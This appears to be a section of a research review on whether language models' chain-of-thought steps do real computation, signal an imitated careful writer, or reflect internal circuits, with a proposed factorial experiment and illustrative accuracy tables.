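*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared three ways to tell when a reasoning model first has its final answer. A probe predicted the answer from the activations while the model was writing, forced answering interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and another model guessed the answer from the text so far.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. The paper calls such reasoning performative. On harder questions, the probe became more accurate as the model wrote, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer. Lanham and colleagues found a similar contrast between easy science questions and algebra when they cut short an older assistant's explanations.

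If a model already has its final answer before it writes any steps, the steps can't have produced that answer. This counts against the computation hypothesis for that question, but not for questions where the answer is still open. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, its answer is fixed from the start, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 30, it would get 6 right if it answered directly, and it gets 24 right after writing steps.

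| | Questions | Right, direct | Right, explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer fixed at the start | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer still open | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 84 |

The steps are performative on 70% of the questions. The whole 18-point gain comes from the other 30%, and computation could account for all of it.

The writer and circuit hypotheses could still apply to answers that settle early, because an instruction to explain might change the answer before the model writes its first step. A researcher could check this by comparing the early answer with the same model's answer when told to respond directly. If the two match, explaining did not change the answer to that question, and none of the hypotheses is needed.

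A model can be likely to succeed from the start without already having the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated a value for each step of a response and found that the share of responses with a high value throughout rose from 24% to 61% when models used their thinking mode. The share whose value was never high fell by almost as much, so the improvement didn't come from more responses recovering midway. The paper concludes that thinking helps by effectively solving more problems before the response begins. But if the value is the chance that continuing from a step leads to the right answer, it can be high because the model reliably writes good steps from there. A model that always solves the egg problem correctly in writing would have a value near 1 before its first word, even if it could never give 30 directly.

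"Early" can also refer to layers. Basu and Chakraborty converted a small distilled model's activations at each layer into predicted tokens and found that the prediction settled by layer 7 of 28. They take this as a sign that the model had decided before using its reasoning. But a model that has already written "19 + 11 = 30" may need only a few layers to copy 30 into its answer, so a prediction that settles in an early layer doesn't mean that the answer came before the written steps.

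### What varies along with the task

Mathematics and factual questions differ in difficulty and training data as well as in the number of serial steps they require. Lanham and colleagues' model scored 96% on ARC Easy when it answered directly, so explaining could add at most four points, whatever the mechanism. Developers also train models on many worked mathematical solutions, so a model may write better explanations in mathematics than in other subjects.

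The answer format often differs too, since many mathematics tests require a number and most other tests offer a few options. Sprague and colleagues checked two tests without options and found no overall gain from explaining first on MuSiQue and a mild one on BiGGen Bench, which requires longer responses. Format still mattered in the study of what people in a story believe, where models often started from the given options and tried to justify one. Making them reason first and then match their conclusion to an option reduced this problem.

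Comparisons between reasoning models have the same weakness. Even when they start from the same base model, distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning learn from different texts and write in different styles. A difference in their attention heads, or in how much they depend on their reasoning steps, could therefore come from the training method, the texts or the style.

Researchers can draw conclusions more easily when they vary one property within a single task. In their letter-string task, Liu and colleagues gradually simplified the hidden rules from six states to three, while keeping the question and the two possible answers the same. Chain of thought still lowered accuracy, so the loss isn't limited to the most complex rules.

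## An experiment that could separate the three explanations

Wang's position paper of April 2026 comes closest to comparing explanations of this kind directly. It considers three hypotheses. The first is that multi-step reasoning takes place mainly in a model's activations, and the written steps report only part of it. The second is that the reasoning takes place mainly in the written steps. The third is that most of the gain comes from extra computation of any sort, such as sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

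These rival explanations only partly match the computation, writer and circuit hypotheses. The view that reasoning happens in the written steps is close to the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis. The generic-computation view covers search and repeated sampling as well as extra positions. The hidden-state view is broader than the circuit hypothesis, because intermediate results in the activations would support it even if the model used the same components when answering directly. None of the rival explanations concerns the kind of writer a model imitates.

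### Wang's conditions and results

Wang sets three conditions for a decisive test. Researchers must change the written steps, the activations and the amount of computation separately. They must pair each change with a matched control to rule out extra text or general disturbance as the cause of its effect. And they must state beforehand which results would support or count against each explanation.

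Six kinds of run would meet these conditions: an unchanged run, one with altered steps, one with text as long as the steps but without their content, one with altered activations, one with a sham change to the activations, and one with only extra computation. Researchers would also check whether they can read the answer from the activations before it appears in the text.

Wang then compared methods on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The methods fell into three families, one for each rival explanation: formats for written steps, ways of steering activations, and ways of sampling or searching. Wang used separate validation questions to choose the best method in each family, then compared those methods at equal resource use. The measure of resource use counts generated tokens, steering operations, calls to checking programs and several other items.

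| Test | Special feature | Best family | Lead over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | None | Activations | 1.9 points |
| HotpotQA (linking facts from documents) | A written search plan is part of the task | Written steps | 2.3 points |
| MATH | A checker helps choose among attempts | Extra computation | 3.4 points |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | Both running code and search matter | No clear winner | 0.6 points |

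In the first three tests, the same family won in all three models. Artificial tasks built with the same four features gave the same winners, with leads of 2.4, 2.1, 3.2 and 0.5 points.

Wang also intervened on the activations that seemed to carry the reasoning. Compared with a sham change on GSM8K-Platinum, disabling them lowered accuracy by 8.6 more points, and copying correct ones into failing runs raised it by 6.3 more points. Corrupting the text while preserving these activations did 4.9 points less damage than disabling the activations while preserving the text, but on HotpotQA it did 1.9 points more.

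Wang concludes that researchers should assume hidden-state reasoning by default, though not for every task. This conclusion would be weaker if fair comparisons repeatedly showed that changing the text has the stronger effect, or that extra computation alone reproduces the gains.

The results are weaker support than the consistent winners suggest, because the leads are small and the tables include neither error margins nor the accuracy of direct answers. The special features also favour particular families, since written steps have an obvious advantage when a written plan is part of the task.

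The compute comparison is also hard to interpret. The winning methods used only 1.25 to 2.25 times as much compute as a direct answer, whereas an ordinary chain of thought on GSM8K can be more than 20 times as long as a direct answer. Yet Llama-3.1-8B solved 86.4% of GSM8K-Platinum with about 1.5 times the compute. When He and colleagues steered the same model, it scored 73.3% on the original GSM8K while writing nearly five times as many tokens as in a direct answer. Wang's direct answers may have contained some working, or the compute measure may give little weight to generated tokens.

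Even if the model's answer clearly followed the preserved activations rather than the corrupted text, that would not rule out the stored-results version, because those activations may include results that the model read from the text before the researcher corrupted it.

### Four kinds of steps

*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes a simpler test that varies only the text. Researchers compare the model's direct answer with the answers it gives after its own steps, correct steps that they supply, steps with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length.

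For the egg problem, the correct steps could be "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." and the corrupted ones could end in 18. If the model uses the number written in the steps, the corrupted version should lead it to answer 29. Comparing the correct steps with irrelevant text controls for length, and comparing them with the model's own steps shows how much its mistakes in those steps reduce its accuracy.

Boman has not reported results yet, and the proposal limits what they could show. If changing one stage of the process reduces errors, the system is sensitive to that change, but another stage may have caused the errors. For example, giving a model correct steps might fix its answer even if its arithmetic was fine and it had misread the question.

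### Varying text, writer and internal state

None of the studies described so far varies the text, the implied writer and the internal state independently. The design proposed below is meant to do so, using controls from those studies.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Text before the answer | None, filler, irrelevant prose, correct steps, the same steps shuffled |
| Implied writer | Careful, careless, unspecified; text requested or volunteered |
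| Internal state | Feature steered up, suppressed, untouched |

In every condition, the prompt ends with "The answer is", and the researcher measures the probability of the right answer. The researcher supplies the text before that phrase, including any steps, so neither the persona nor the steering can change it. The text stops before the final result, so the model still has to add 11 in the egg problem.

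All the texts have the same length, say 60 tokens. The direct-answer condition has no such text, so its prompt has 60 filler tokens before the question, where Brauer and colleagues found that fillers don't help. The answer then comes at the same position in every condition, which matters because Baherwani and colleagues suspected that position alone can affect accuracy.

Small mismatches in length probably wouldn't matter much. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many explanations from each of 25 models and paired short and long ones that followed the same plan, with the long one at least 1.5 times as long. On 500 MATH problems, the longer explanations were 0.5 points less accurate in most families of reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Where longer explanations did better, they tended to contain more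 checking.

To vary the implied writer, the prompt describes the writer's care rather than expertise. One version could present the text as an answer key that a teacher has checked line by line, and another as homework that a student rushed through. A third version leaves the writer unspecified and uses a neutral sentence of the same length. Half of the conditions that contain text also include an instruction to show the working, because the writer hypothesis predicts a larger gain when the writer seems to have shown the steps without being asked.

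Researchers should test a base model whose training text they can search, along with the assistant made from it. The OLMo models would suit, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. Researchers could find answer keys and rushed homework in that data and count how often each is right. If the two are equally accurate, the writer hypothesis predicts that the model will be equally accurate when imitating either one, so finding no difference would not be evidence against the hypothesis. Testing the assistant as well would show whether its training has already produced any gain that could come from imitating a careful writer. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) already compares persona effects across training stages in OLMo models.

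Researchers should steer a feature that raises accuracy when the model is free to write, as He and colleagues' feature does. They should choose the feature using questions separate from those in the experiment, and steer from the first token of each question onward so that the feature has time to affect the calculation. They also need a control, such as steering along a random direction with equal strength. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing the damage from replacing activations at the explanation's tokens with that from matched replacements elsewhere.

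Excluding the sham, the design has 81 conditions. Direct answering has nine, one for each combination of three writers and three internal states. Each of the four texts has 18, because researchers also vary whether the prompt requests the text. Running the same 1,000 questions in every condition takes 81,000 short runs per model. Baherwani and colleagues also used the same 1,000 problems in every condition of a task, which allows comparisons question by question.

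### Reading the results

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time when it answers directly and 80% of the time after correct steps. Each hypothesis can explain this gain, but they predict different results when an experiment varies the factors separately. The following accuracies are invented. The computation column assumes the stored-results version, and the mixed case combines several causes.

| Text | Writer | Feature | Computation | Writer | Circuit | Mixed |
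|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careless | Suppressed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| None | Careful | Suppressed | 40% | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| None | Careless | Up | 40% | 40% | 80% | 42% |
| None | Careful | Up | 40% | 80% | 80% | 46% |
| Steps | Careless | Suppressed | 80% | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Steps | Careful | Suppressed | 80% | 80% | 40% | 62% |
| Steps | Careless | Up | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
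| Steps | Careful | Up | 80% | 80% | 80% | 84% |

A factor's main effect is the average change in accuracy from switching that factor, taken over all combinations of the other factors. In the mixed case, the four conditions with steps average 71% and the four without average 43%, so the main effect of steps is 28 points. A careful writer raises accuracy by 4 points on average, and the feature raises it by 12.

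An interaction measures how much one factor changes the effect of another. With the feature up, steps raise accuracy from 44% to 82%, or 38 points. With the feature suppressed, they raise it from 42% to 60%, or 18 points. The interaction is the difference between these gains:

38 − 18 = 20 points

With this interaction, the feature's 12-point main effect is the average of a 2-point gain without steps and a 22-point gain with them. In this case, the components behind the feature mostly help the model when it has steps to work from. They may only copy 19 from the text. Researchers could check this by replacing the steps with a bare list of results, "24, 19".

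The writer hypothesis predicts an interaction in the conditions that the table leaves out. Correct steps should help a lot when the prompt doesn't specify a writer, because they are evidence of a careful one, but very little when the prompt has already made a careful writer nearly certain. If steps help equally in both cases, the benefit probably comes from something other than identifying the writer.

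The other texts divide the gain further. In the mixed case, with an unspecified writer and an untouched feature, the results might be:

| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Irrelevant prose | 45% |
| Filler | 46% |
| Shuffled steps | 60% |
| Correct steps | 78% |

Filler gives 3 points of the full 35-point gain, which is an estimate of what extra positions contribute. Shuffled steps give 14 more, and putting the steps in order adds the last 18. The 14 points could come from results that survive the shuffling or from associated words, so researchers should add Boman's corrupted steps. If the model still answers 30 after reading 18 in a corrupted step, it may be relying on other words, or it may have ignored the steps and solved the problem itself.

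### When the persona changes more than the writer

In ordinary use, a persona prompt changes the steps a model writes as well as its answer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) therefore compares responses to the same task with and without a persona. It measures expert depth, completeness, invented real-world detail and how strictly the model follows instructions, rather than the accuracy of the final answer. Supplying the steps prevents the persona from changing them, but it also rules out any benefit a careful persona might bring by leading the model to write better steps.

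A supplementary experiment could measure that route with causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through something else. Suppose a model writes its own steps and is right 80% of the time with a careful persona and 60% with a careless one. If accuracy rises to 77% when researchers give the careless version the careful version's steps, the steps account for 17 of the 20 points and the persona's direct influence for the other 3. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this method to planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and found that a hint could affect the answer partly through the written steps even when the steps never mentioned it.

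The wording of a persona can also affect answers, apart from the character it describes. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) showed models the same opinions on moral dilemmas but varied who supposedly held them. Opinions attributed to the model's own earlier judgment had more influence, but that version of the prompt contained both "Note that" and "your". Separate tests of the two phrases showed that "your" was responsible. Researchers should similarly test several descriptions of a careful writer and keep them short, since Hu and colleagues found that longer expert descriptions did more harm.

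The effect of the imitated writer may also be very small. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on about 14,000 MMLU questions, changing one word in the prompt, for example from "good student" to "bad student". Negative descriptions lowered the average probability of the right answer by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones.

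A standard formula gives the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* ≈ 7.84 · *d* / δ²

*d* is the share of questions that the model gets right in only one of the two conditions. If *d* is 10%, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 870 questions and detecting a 0.3-point difference takes about 87,000. Measuring probabilities instead of counting right answers can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, and Poonia and Jain's difference was clearly significant. But 1,000 questions would be enough for the main purpose, because an effect too small to detect with that many couldn't explain a 40-point gain.

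### Keeping steering and text under control

Steering usually makes a model write more, which the design prevents by measuring the answer immediately. But a feature that triggers step-by-step writing may still make "Let" more likely after "The answer is", which would lower the probability of every number. Researchers should therefore compare the probability of 30 with the probabilities of wrong numbers. If steering makes 30 more likely relative to the wrong numbers, the model is calculating better, even if a word like "Let" is more likely than any number.

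Filler text may lower accuracy because it is unfamiliar to the model. To reduce this effect, researchers can include worked examples with the same filler and try several kinds. The irrelevant prose measures the model's accuracy with ordinary text of that length. Researchers could also let the model write the filler. Brauer and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 did this successfully in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on linked equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting. But the successful attempts may not be typical, so supplied filler gives a fairer comparison.

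Even correct steps can be unfamiliar to the model if someone else wrote them. Wang and Reid used a procedure that accepts or rejects each token of a text according to the model's own probabilities. The procedure rejected the first token of all 335 longer rewrites they tried, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt. The best remedy is to sample explanations from the model under a neutral prompt, keep a correct one for each question and use it in every condition that needs steps.

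Small models may also copy the last number they see. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) took GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B had solved with written steps and changed the text before its answer. When the text had correct steps but a wrong final number, the model was right 8% of the time and usually copied the wrong number. When Liu ended the text before the final result, accuracy rose to 40%, compared with 11% with no steps. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied more selectively, so the experiment should use models of at least that size and leave out the final result.

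The same tendency complicates shuffling. Liu found that shuffling the other steps but keeping the answer step at the end removed 93% to 99% of the damage in two small models, so the last number should stay in place. Researchers should also shuffle words or short blocks instead of whole lines, because *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that reasoning models lose almost nothing when the lines of a chain are reordered. A single random order could be unusually helpful or harmful, so it makes sense to average over several, as *CRoS* (2026) does when it measures how much reordering lowers the probability of a model's original answer.

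### Choosing questions with room for gains

Easy questions leave no room for gains, but questions can also be too hard. Qwen3-235B got almost none of Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic right when it answered directly, and no filler helped. Researchers could run a pilot, adjusting the number of operations until accuracy is around 40% for direct answers and around 80% after steps. They should use the pilot to choose a type of problem, then generate new questions of that type. If they kept only the questions the model had missed, its score would tend to rise by chance on the next attempt.

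The 100% limit on accuracy can also produce a false interaction. Suppose a careful persona multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.33 in every condition. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70% for direct answers, but only from 95% to 97.8% for answers after steps. In percentage points, the persona seems to work much better without steps, although its effect on the odds is the same. Researchers should therefore check whether an interaction also appears in the odds before interpreting it.
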